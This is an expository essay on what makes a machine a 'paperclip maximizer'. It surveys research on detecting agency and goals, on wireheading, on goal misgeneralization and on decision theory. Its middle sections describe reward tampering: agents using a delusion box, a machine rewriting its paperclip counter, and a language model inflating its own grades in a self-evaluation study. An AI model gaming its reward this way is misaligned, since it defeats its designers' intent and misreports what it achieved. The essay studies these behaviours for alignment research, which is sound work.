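Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The possible devices chose each move based only on the square in front and the previous move. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

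| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

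The difference of 6.85 in the second row means the path was about 940 times as probable if the triangle was an agent. The third row gives some support to allowing for incompetent agents. The triangle took nearly twice as long as it needed to, but the balloon was hard enough to reach that a goal still explained the path better than a set of reactions did.

The method can't tell our three machines apart if their choices are too simple. Suppose that each machine chooses T times between bending wire and melting paperclips, always in the same situation, and bends wire k times. If the possible goals are more paperclips and fewer paperclips, the formulas for agents and devices both reduce to

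1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of T. The probability of being an agent therefore stays at one half, whether the machine always makes paperclips, always melts them or tosses a coin. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make this complaint in general terms: when there are very few things a system could do, a goal can't shorten the description of what it did.

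The method does better if the machines have to cross a factory floor with a paperclip press at one end and a furnace at the other. Suppose the melting machine takes 20 steps straight to the furnace, and each step is the only best one for reaching the furnace and a wrong one for reaching the press. With four possible directions, an agent that wants to reach the press has three wrong moves at each step. The furnace is then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times better than the press as an explanation of the path. This excludes the perverse paperclip-lover, but again by assumption, because the hypotheses don't include an agent that reliably picks the worst move. They do include agents that are wrong at every step, but these agents choose at random among the wrong moves, so they would hardly ever walk straight to the furnace.

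On this account, an agent can have a goal and fail to reach it, because only its path counts. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to a different one. When agents could change goals, the agent explanation scored 30.30 and the device explanation 64.49, so the triangle counted as having pursued a balloon it never reached. A machine that goes straight towards the press and breaks down one step away could likewise be a paperclip maximizer. One that has never moved would remain at one half, because there is no behaviour to explain.

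### Changing what the levers do

Kenton and colleagues argue that what a system does isn't enough to show that it has a goal. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. In their example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as anything an engineer could design, but it isn't an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent under this definition, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

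Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, these numbers change places. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to notice, will start going left.

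We can test the paperclip machines in the same way. In the original factory, the left lever bends wire into paperclips and the right lever melts them. Engineers swap the connections and give each machine time to discover the change. A machine that wants more paperclips will switch from the left lever to the right, and one that wants fewer will switch from the right to the left. A machine that follows the rule "pull the right lever" will keep pulling it, and so will start making paperclips. The random machine will keep choosing at random. The swap therefore distinguishes the machine that wants fewer paperclips from the one that follows the rule, which watching them in the original factory could not do because both pulled the right lever there.

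The experiment doesn't distinguish a machine that hates paperclips from one that loves them but always makes the worst choice. After the swap, the left lever is the worst one for making paperclips, so the perverse paperclip-lover moves to it too. To prove that their method correctly identifies agents and their goals, Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent makes the best choice for its goal in every situation. The experiment shows that the number of paperclips affects what the machine does, and this assumption then determines whether we conclude that the machine wants more paperclips or fewer.

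A further experiment separates final goals from instrumental ones. The mouse changes its behaviour when the ice gets more slippery, which might suggest that it cares where it ends up. The experimenter then makes the arrival of the cheese independent of the mouse's position, and lets the mouse learn this. If the mouse stops reacting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Engineers could use the same test on a machine that hoards wire. If it stops hoarding once wire no longer helps it make paperclips, wire was not a final goal.

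Many ordinary machines fail the lever test alone but pass it when combined with the process that created them. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes. A paperclip machine with a fixed program might also fail the test alone and pass it together with its engineers. It would then be more accurate to say that the engineers wanted paperclips and built a machine to get them.

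A machine can pass the test without having made any paperclips. It might be in an empty warehouse, where nothing it does makes any difference. The test is whether it would change its behaviour if somebody put wire behind one door and then, after it had learned to go there, moved the wire behind another.

### Scoring goal-directedness

Both of these methods sort systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each system by how well a particular goal predicts its behaviour. The paper calls this score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

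To calculate it for a single decision, we first imagine a family of agents that all have the utility function U but pursue it with different degrees of competence. In situation s, the probability that such an agent takes action a is

π_β(a | s) = exp(β E[U | a, s]) / Σ_b exp(β E[U | b, s])

where the sum is over all available actions b. The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes more likely to take the action with the highest expected utility. We then find the β that best predicts the real system's policy π, and compare that prediction with random guessing among n actions:

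MEG = max_β E_π[ln π_β(a | s)] − ln(1/n)

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards some cheese 80 per cent of the time and away from it otherwise. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

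If our machines choose between making and melting paperclips, and U is the number of paperclips, the machine that always makes them scores 0.69 and the random machine scores 0. The machine that always melts them also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, and an agent with a large negative β reliably takes the worst action as measured by U. This time the hypotheses include an agent that wants paperclips but reliably melts them, and that hypothesis predicts the machine's behavior perfectly.

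MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and say it fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance was an accident, since a machine that always gets the worst result isn't getting it by accident. They also suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random choice, which gives the melting machine a score of −0.69. This version seems better for our purposes, since it would be strange to call the melting machine and the machine with a full warehouse equally good examples of paperclip maximizers. But adding the minus sign is a choice about how to describe the machine, and the data don't require it.

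A system's MEG score depends on expected utility, so bad luck doesn't reduce it. Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between a crate with a 10 per cent chance of containing wire and one with a 1 per cent chance. If it always opens the better crate and always finds it empty, it scores 0.69 and has no paperclips. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its decisions can't affect. A machine with a rod jammed in its arm would score zero for paperclips even if it kept sending the right signals to the arm. The dispositional account of goals, on which the machine would still have paperclips as its goal, seems more plausible here. We could reconcile the two by treating MEG as a measure of the evidence for a goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't mean that a system lacks it.

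They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made it act at random more often, from 10 to 90 per cent of the time. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. This lowered even an optimal agent's score for the goal it had been given, because more policies would have done well by chance. Similarly, if almost anything a machine did in a factory produced paperclips, we would have little reason to think that the machine wanted them.

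When MacDermott and colleagues let a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted the optimal agent, the score stayed high on the easier tasks. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as though it wanted to reach only those. This makes it hard to identify a goal exactly. A machine that wants paperclips of every kind, but always makes steel ones because steel is nearest, will look as though it wants only steel ones.

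The score also depends on which variables U includes. If U can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function, which is the trivial result again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only effects on other things, such as the cheese. They also warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them into different surroundings. They suggest that looking at the algorithm inside a system might avoid some of these problems, although researchers can't yet do this well for neural networks.

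### When would the perverse description be right?

None of these methods uses behaviour alone to rule out the paperclip-lover that always makes the worst choice. We might learn more by looking inside the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand and must call or fold. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants to win money, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him.

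If Alice wants money, she probably judged from the cards that she was likely to win. If she wants Bob to win, she probably judged from his confidence that she was likely to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each possibility. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs make the same choice in this game, but anyone who could read Alice's program would know which goal she had, provided that its variables meant what their names suggested.

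The inside of the melting machine could be informative in the same way. Suppose it predicts how many paperclips each plan would produce, looks for wire, records every melted paperclip as a loss, and orders repairs to its press. Its only fault is in the last step, where a reversed comparison sends the worst plan to the motors instead of the best. Almost everything in this machine is organized around getting more paperclips, so it is reasonable to call it a paperclip-lover with a fault. But if the machine also repaired its furnace instead of its press, searched for hidden paperclips instead of wire, and recorded each melted paperclip as a gain, calling it a paperclip-lover would add nothing, because we would have to say that every part was reversed, leaving none that worked in favour of paperclips.

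On this approach, the perverse description is right when the reversal is local. It is also easier to justify if the machine treats the reversal as a fault after discovering it. An engineer who deletes one misplaced minus sign is then repairing a paperclip maximizer, even though the machine has never made a paperclip.

Evidence from a machine's internal states could in principle apply even to machines that do nothing. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) asks whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about hidden features of its environment, which it acts on to pursue a goal. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) Even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation, in which its internal states influence the hidden features,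 but Biehl and Virgo note that these "actions" exist only in the interpretation. Of the proposals, this one most readily counts a machine that makes no paperclips as a paperclip maximizer, and probably too readily. A computer that only ranks possible futures could be interpreted as making paperclips, but that interpretation wouldn't give it any tendency to make them.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

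All the methods so far require somebody to choose which goals to consider, which variables to measure, or where the machine ends. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable, and that a system has agency only relative to such choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from an account of agency with four conditions and argue that each depends on a choice:

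- **Individuality.** An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. But if a person is holding a stick, we can draw the boundary with the stick inside or outside.
- **Source of action.** An agent originates its own actions, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. But whether a causal model identifies something as an agent depends on which variables are in the model.
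- **Normativity.** An agent has goals. But we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptivity.** An agent changes its outputs in response to its inputs. But a policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of policy does.

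Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame too, since it requires all four. They say their argument is purely philosophical, and that they have neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof.

The argument is weaker for some conditions than for others. Moving the boundary usually changes which system we are talking about. The paperclip machine alone may fail the lever test while the machine and its engineers together pass it, but this doesn't show that one system both has and lacks agency. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case doesn't rest on individuality alone. The choice of variables is also less arbitrary than they suggest. If a researcher leaves paperclips out of a causal model and finds no agent, we would naturally say the researcher missed it, just as a doctor who doesn't take a patient's temperature may miss a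 fever.

Goals are the strongest case, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that many goals fit the same behaviour. But that result alone doesn't show that the choice between them is arbitrary. Some frames are better than others for predicting what a system will do under new conditions. If we say that the broken thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, we should expect it to respond when an open window cools the room to 15. If it does nothing, we were wrong, whatever frame we started from. Abel and colleagues mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible way to choose frames, but say it is still unclear which principles for choosing them are defensible. If a good principle exists, agency could depend on a frame without the choice of frame being arbitrary.

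Frame-dependence also doesn't rule out a failing paperclip maximizer. A train's speed depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose the ground as our frame, the train can be late. Likewise, once we fix the machine's boundary, the variables and the standard for having a goal, whether the machine pursues paperclips and whether it gets any are separate factual questions. We can't change the frame after seeing the results, because we could then count the melting machine as a success instead of a failure by answering a different question.

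### Language models

Researchers have begun to look for goals and preferences in large language models, where all these choices are difficult. A model's outputs are text, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how goal-directed a model is towards its own text would tell us little, because that comes close to the trivial case.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look at the model's internal activity instead. They call a policy more goal-directed if it is more likely to have come from optimizing a reward than from some less goal-directed process. Rewards that are sparse, meaning that only a few situations have any, should produce especially far-sighted policies. Their score is a ratio, for example

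G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | dense reward)

Researchers first tested the approach on 10,000 small artificial environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. They found optimal policies for half of the environments and assigned random policies to the rest, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in a state when it could have moved on.

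Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each answer, to imitate dense rewards, and others from only one randomly chosen token, to imitate sparse rewards. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could also distinguish the two groups when copies were fine-tuned on a second set of problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten tokens between them. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70 per cent for the dense case and call their results preliminary. The experiment shows that the way a model learned leaves a detectable trace. It doesn't show that the model has a goal, and the method couldn't distinguish a model whose goal is paperclips from one whose goal is staples.

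In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred, then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation. More capable models' answers fitted a single utility function better and contained fewer circular preferences. If a model consistently chose whichever outcome had more paperclips, its fitted utility would increase with the number of paperclips.

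Such a ranking would be better evidence than a trivial utility function, because the same outcomes appear in many pairs and the answers could have been inconsistent. But the method forces the model to choose, so a small bias between outcomes it is otherwise indifferent to can look like a preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued in "Randomness, Not Representation" (2025) that surveys of models' cultural values are unreliable partly for similar reasons, since the answers change a good deal with the questions' format. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles models endorse in general terms with their choices in specific scenarios, and found that a minor change in a question's format could often reverse the choice.

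Even perfectly consistent answers would not show whether a model's ranking guides its actions. The model might rank outcomes by paperclips because it wants them, or because it has learned to answer questions as a paperclip maximizer would. To tell these apart, one could give the model control of a simulated factory without mentioning preferences, let it discover which of two levers makes paperclips, and then switch which lever makes them. If the model changed levers to keep making paperclips, and still did so when the instructions were reworded, we would have much better evidence that its ranking guides its actions.

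## Is it still a paperclip maximizer if it pursues a stand-in for paperclips?

A machine could keep switching levers to make paperclips without caring about paperclips. Suppose a counter on the factory wall goes up by one for every paperclip that leaves the press. A machine that wanted only a high number on the counter would also make paperclips, until it learned how to open the counter's casing and change the number directly.

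### Raising the count

Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, after 1954 experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau model it with a hypothetical device called the delusion box. The box alters the signal the world sends to the agent, and the agent receives only the altered version. The agent writes the program that alters the signal, so it can choose what it observes. They ask which of four idealized agents would use the box.

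The first maximizes reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its signal. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existing, and r the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth more than p, and leaving it alone is worth less than p × r + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

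p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, that happens when the agent is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal depends only on what it observes. Suppose the goal is to see a full warehouse, the agent can achieve it only once, and each step of delay halves its value. If the box can show a full warehouse in one step and filling a real one takes five, the agent will use the box when p exceeds 2⁻⁴, or one in sixteen. The predicting agent gets a point for every signal it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

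Only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box consistently. It tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can, and signals it wrote itself are little help with that. Ring and Orseau present all these claims as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only one that plans with full knowledge of its environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

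The three agents that use the box all compute utility from their input signal. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes two steps instead. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then computes utility from the modelled environment. For our machine, the difference matters as soon as it can reach the counter:

| Plan | Paperclips in the modelled world | Number on the counter |
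|---|---|---|
| Bend the wire | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite the counter | 0 | 999,999 |

A machine that scores plans by the middle column bends the wire, and one that scores them by the last column rewrites the counter.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent gets a point whenever its action matches a hidden variable, which it has to infer from two visible ones. The variables follow a repeating pattern that breaks about once in a hundred steps. If the agent used a delusion box, it would gradually lose track of the hidden variable and score fewer points, so it doesn't use the box. Hibbard argues from examples and doesn't prove that every agent of this type would do the same. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it. A paperclip maximizer in such a world could cover its cameras and go on making paperclips.

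The machine could directly raise the modelled number of paperclips, which is also just a number inside it, but it has no reason to. It chooses between plans by what its present model predicts, and the model predicts that overwriting this number would produce no paperclips. An engineer could mistakenly build a machine that maximizes whatever is stored in that part of its memory, but that would be another counter machine, with an internal counter.

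The counter machine was never a paperclip maximizer in the preference sense, even while it was filling the warehouse. Arbital's definition refers to paperclips "existing", and this machine made them only because that was the easiest way to raise the number on its counter. The model-based machine is a paperclip maximizer, though a false belief can still make it fail. If a prankster makes the counter run fast, the machine may believe it has plenty of paperclips and shut down a press it should have repaired. When it discovers the prank, it will want the counter fixed, whereas the counter machine would want the counter to keep running fast.

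Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tried something similar with two small language models. In one condition, each model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized news articles this way, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, both were about 0.20. Llama overrated its summaries by about 0.92 when its grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the reward explains only part of the inflation. The self-graded reward didn't depend on the quality of the summaries, so it would be wrong to call the result a summary maximizer that had gone wrong. The experiment shows that training made Llama give high grades, but it doesn't show that Llama wanted them.

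### When the model no longer contains paperclips

Computing utility from a model creates a different problem, because the agent may replace the model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "ontology" for an agent's model of its environment, including the kinds of things the model contains. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms. Its utility function assigns numbers to states of the old model, so the agent can't use it to evaluate states of the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

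He tries to resolve it with a map φ from the new model to the old. For each new state s, φ gives a probability φ(t | s) to each old state t. The utility of the new state is then the average utility of its old counterparts:

U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

To find φ, de Blanc also defines a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps until each model simulates the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. This method matches states by how they behave, regardless of their names.

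He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A search that started from random maps and kept the best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. The new right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other position has 0, which seems correct.

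The middle of the new corridor has no exact counterpart in the old one, so φ divides it almost equally between the two inner positions of the old corridor. This doesn't affect de Blanc's agent. But if the agent had wanted to stand second from the left, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle, even though the original goal included no partial credit. A paperclip machine could likewise count a certain curl of wire as half a paperclip because its old model had no exact counterpart for it.

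De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take a more general approach and give conditions that guarantee that the concepts in one model translate into another. They assume that the two models make the same predictions about observations. A machine in an ontological crisis has usually changed models because the new one predicts better, so their guarantee doesn't directly cover it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the question of whether an alien mind could use concepts that ours cannot express, even if its model made the same predictions as ours.

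If a good translation exists, the machine is still a paperclip maximizer, just as a thirsty person who learns chemistry still wants water. If several translations are equally good but disagree about what to make, it may be indeterminate whether the machine still wants paperclips or something slightly different. There may also be no match. In Hibbard's proposal, the designer describes the things that matter and the agent looks for them in the model it has learned. If it finds nothing that fits, it either fails or keeps looking. A machine in this position still has the word "paperclip" in its program, but it can't rank any two outcomes by the number of paperclips. So it isn't a paperclip maximizer in the preference sense, though it could become one again if it found a match.

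De Blanc notes that a designer could avoid the crisis by defining utility entirely in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. The counter machine could then adopt a quantum model of physics without a crisis. He rejects this solution because the designer cares about the world, and the agent might manipulate its inputs.

### Trained on paperclips, wanting something else

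So far we have assumed that the engineers write the machine's goal themselves. If they train the machine instead, it may learn a goal that only correlated with making paperclips during training. This would be an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

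In one experiment, a program learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another experiment, they rewarded a program for reaching a yellow line in a maze, and then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Training had not favoured lines over yellow things, because every reward came from reaching a yellow line.

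It can be hard to say exactly what such a program has learned to pursue. In the CoinRun program, the part that chose the moves and the part that helped to train it learned different stand-ins for the coin. The second part, called a critic, estimated how well things were going, and it gave its highest scores to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers let the character pass through that wall, it kept running right every time.

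*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can leave such a mistake in place. Suppose the only shiny bent wire in 99 of every 100 training factories is in paperclips, and the last factory also has hairpins. A machine that wants any shiny bent wire does badly only in the last one. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the engineers accept any machine whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, this one can pass. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose the training situations in which the machine falls furthest short of the best possible result, which would keep sending it to the factory with hairpins. They prove that the idealized version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization within the range of situations available for training, but the versions they tested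 sometimes still produced it.

A newer study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), looks at what takes the place of the intended goal. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Most of the agents learned to find one object and were then trained again, usually with a different object. Brown and Young then placed the agents in mazes with other pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. They used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects absent from their training.

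Values learned in the first stage also persisted through the second, so a machine trained on staples and then on paperclips might still value staples. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, whereas the earlier program had preferred the yellow gem to the red line. These are small programs in simple mazes, but the difference suggests it would be hard to guess, without testing, which stand-in a machine had learned.

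### What a machine is for and what it wants

The machine's purpose is to make paperclips, because that is what the engineers who trained it on shiny wire intended, but what it wants depends on what training produced. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, though people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

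The reward can differ from both the purpose and the goal. If the engineers reward whatever raises the counter and the machine learns to tamper with it, the machine earns a high reward without doing what they intended. If they reward real paperclips and it learns to want shiny wire, it will pursue hairpins when it finds them, which neither earns the reward nor serves their purpose. Better rewards could prevent the first failure, but Langosco and colleagues point out that the second can happen even when the reward is exactly right.

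If the name "paperclip maximizer" refers to a machine's purpose, a machine can be a paperclip maximizer without maximizing paperclips. For example, engineers might build a machine to produce as many paperclips as possible, but training leaves it wanting shiny bent wire, so it fills the warehouse with hairpins. Unlike Millikan's diseased heart, this machine may be in perfect working order and very good at collecting hairpins. If the name refers to the machine's preferences, it was never a paperclip maximizer, even when every piece of wire it collected was a paperclip.

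The purpose can also still apply after an ontological crisis, because the engineers still know what a paperclip is when the machine's model no longer contains any. But the purpose is a poor guide to what the machine will do. To predict what the machine will do with a delivery of hairpins, the company has to find out what goal the machine learned, and it can't infer that from the word "paperclip" in the original order.

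## Does wanting the most paperclips settle what a maximizer does?

Even if the company finds out that its machine wants real paperclips and nothing else, it may still be unable to predict what the machine will do. Two machines can rank outcomes the same way and hold the same beliefs about their situation, yet act differently because they follow different decision theories. A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action based on beliefs and preferences. The rule of maximizing expected utility is incomplete until we specify which probabilities to use in the calculation, and philosophers disagree about that.

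### Newcomb's problem in paperclips

The physicist William Newcomb invented a problem that illustrates the disagreement, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In a paperclip version, a clear box holds 1,000 paperclips, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 or none. A machine can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor predicted which it would do, and he is right 99 per cent of the time about either choice. He put 1,000,000 paperclips in the opaque box if he predicted that the machine would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The machine knows all this.

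| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

A machine that follows evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the machine takes the action. If it takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw this, so the expected numbers of paperclips are

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

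Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

and it takes one box. It would do so even if the predictor were only slightly better than a coin toss, as long as he was right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

A machine that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action would cause, and nothing it does now can change what the predictor did yesterday. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box yields 1,000,000q paperclips on average, and taking both yields 1,000,000q + 1,000. The machine takes both because that adds 1,000 paperclips whatever q is.

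Reasoning of the form "whatever the state of the world, this action is better" can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. The causal machine doesn't make this mistake, because taking only one box is a sign that the predictor filled it but doesn't cause the predictor to have filled it.

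Before they choose, the two machines can agree about the predictor's accuracy, what causes what, and the value of every outcome. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't favor either machine, because it concerns gambles whose probabilities are already fixed. The encyclopedia describes a more general theorem by James Joyce that yields either decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities.

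### Which machine maximizes paperclips?

If 100 machines of each kind faced this choice, and the predictor was wrong about one of each, the evidential machines would collect 99,000,000 paperclips and the causal machines 1,100,000. The evidential machines seem obviously better at maximizing paperclips. People who favour taking one box often challenge those who favour both to explain why the supposedly smarter choice leaves them with less money.

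Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that he and his fellow two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have the million. A causal machine that finds the opaque box empty leaves with 1,000 paperclips, the most it could have got. An evidential machine that finds the box full leaves with a million but could have had 1,000 more. So in the achievement sense, all 100 causal machines maximized paperclips and none of the evidential machines did.

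*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) holds that a rational person asks what would happen if they performed each act. Lewis quotes its explanation of why one-boxers get rich: if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will get rich. On this view, getting the million is not evidence of good judgment.

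Lewis asked whether one-boxers must at least accept that a predictor could reward irrationality, and he concluded that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that he will fill the opaque box only when he foresees a choice that is irrational by evidential standards. If either choice is irrational, making it is excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational. If the choices are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never fills the box and taking both wins by 1,000, which breaks the tie. Every case leads to a contradiction, so one-boxers can consistently deny that anyone could reward irrationality this way, except by surprise. Lewis regretfully calls the dispute a standoff.

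Newcomb's predictor may also not reward irrationality at all, since he rewards machines for taking one box, whatever their reasons. Chappell (2010), in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who reasons too well. That demon does punish rationality, and nobody can escape him by acting differently. A commenter objects that the demon is therefore a poor model for Newcomb's problem, where only the choice matters and a machine of any design could take one box.

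The causal side has a better case when an action is a sign of something that nobody rewards. Suppose that a hidden defect makes some machines more likely to oil their presses and also makes the presses crack. A sound press makes 1,000 paperclips per shift and a cracked one makes 100. Oiling adds 50 in either case. Of the machines that oil their presses, 90 per cent have the defect, compared with 10 per cent of those that don't. An evidential machine that knows only this calculates

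Oil: 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 1,050 = 240

Don't oil: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 910

and leaves the press dry. It has thrown away 50 paperclips to avoid receiving bad news. A defender of evidential decision theory could reply that a machine might notice its inclination to oil before choosing. The choice would then tell it nothing more about the defect, and it could oil the press. But this reply depends on how much the machine knows about itself.

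The definition of a paperclip maximizer also doesn't clearly favour either side. Arbital defines it as an agent that takes the action it believes will "lead to" the most paperclips, which sounds causal. But Yudkowsky, who contributed to that site, defends taking one box, so he presumably didn't intend the words to exclude machines that do. If we instead define a maximizer as an agent that acts on its preferences, we have to decide how it ranks its own actions. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, points out that causal theorists must allow rational agents to choose an act that is less desirable than an available alternative. In our example, the causal machine takes both boxes even though it would rather learn that it had taken one, since that news would mean it probably had a million paperclips.

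### Agreeing in advance to lose paperclips

Causal theorists can accept part of the one-boxers' argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before facing Newcomb's problem, even if taking one box is irrational when the time comes. If a causal machine heard about the test before the predictor examined it, it would rewire itself to take only the opaque box, because the rewiring would cause the predictor to fill that box. When it took the test the next day, it would therefore leave behind the 1,000 paperclips in the other box.

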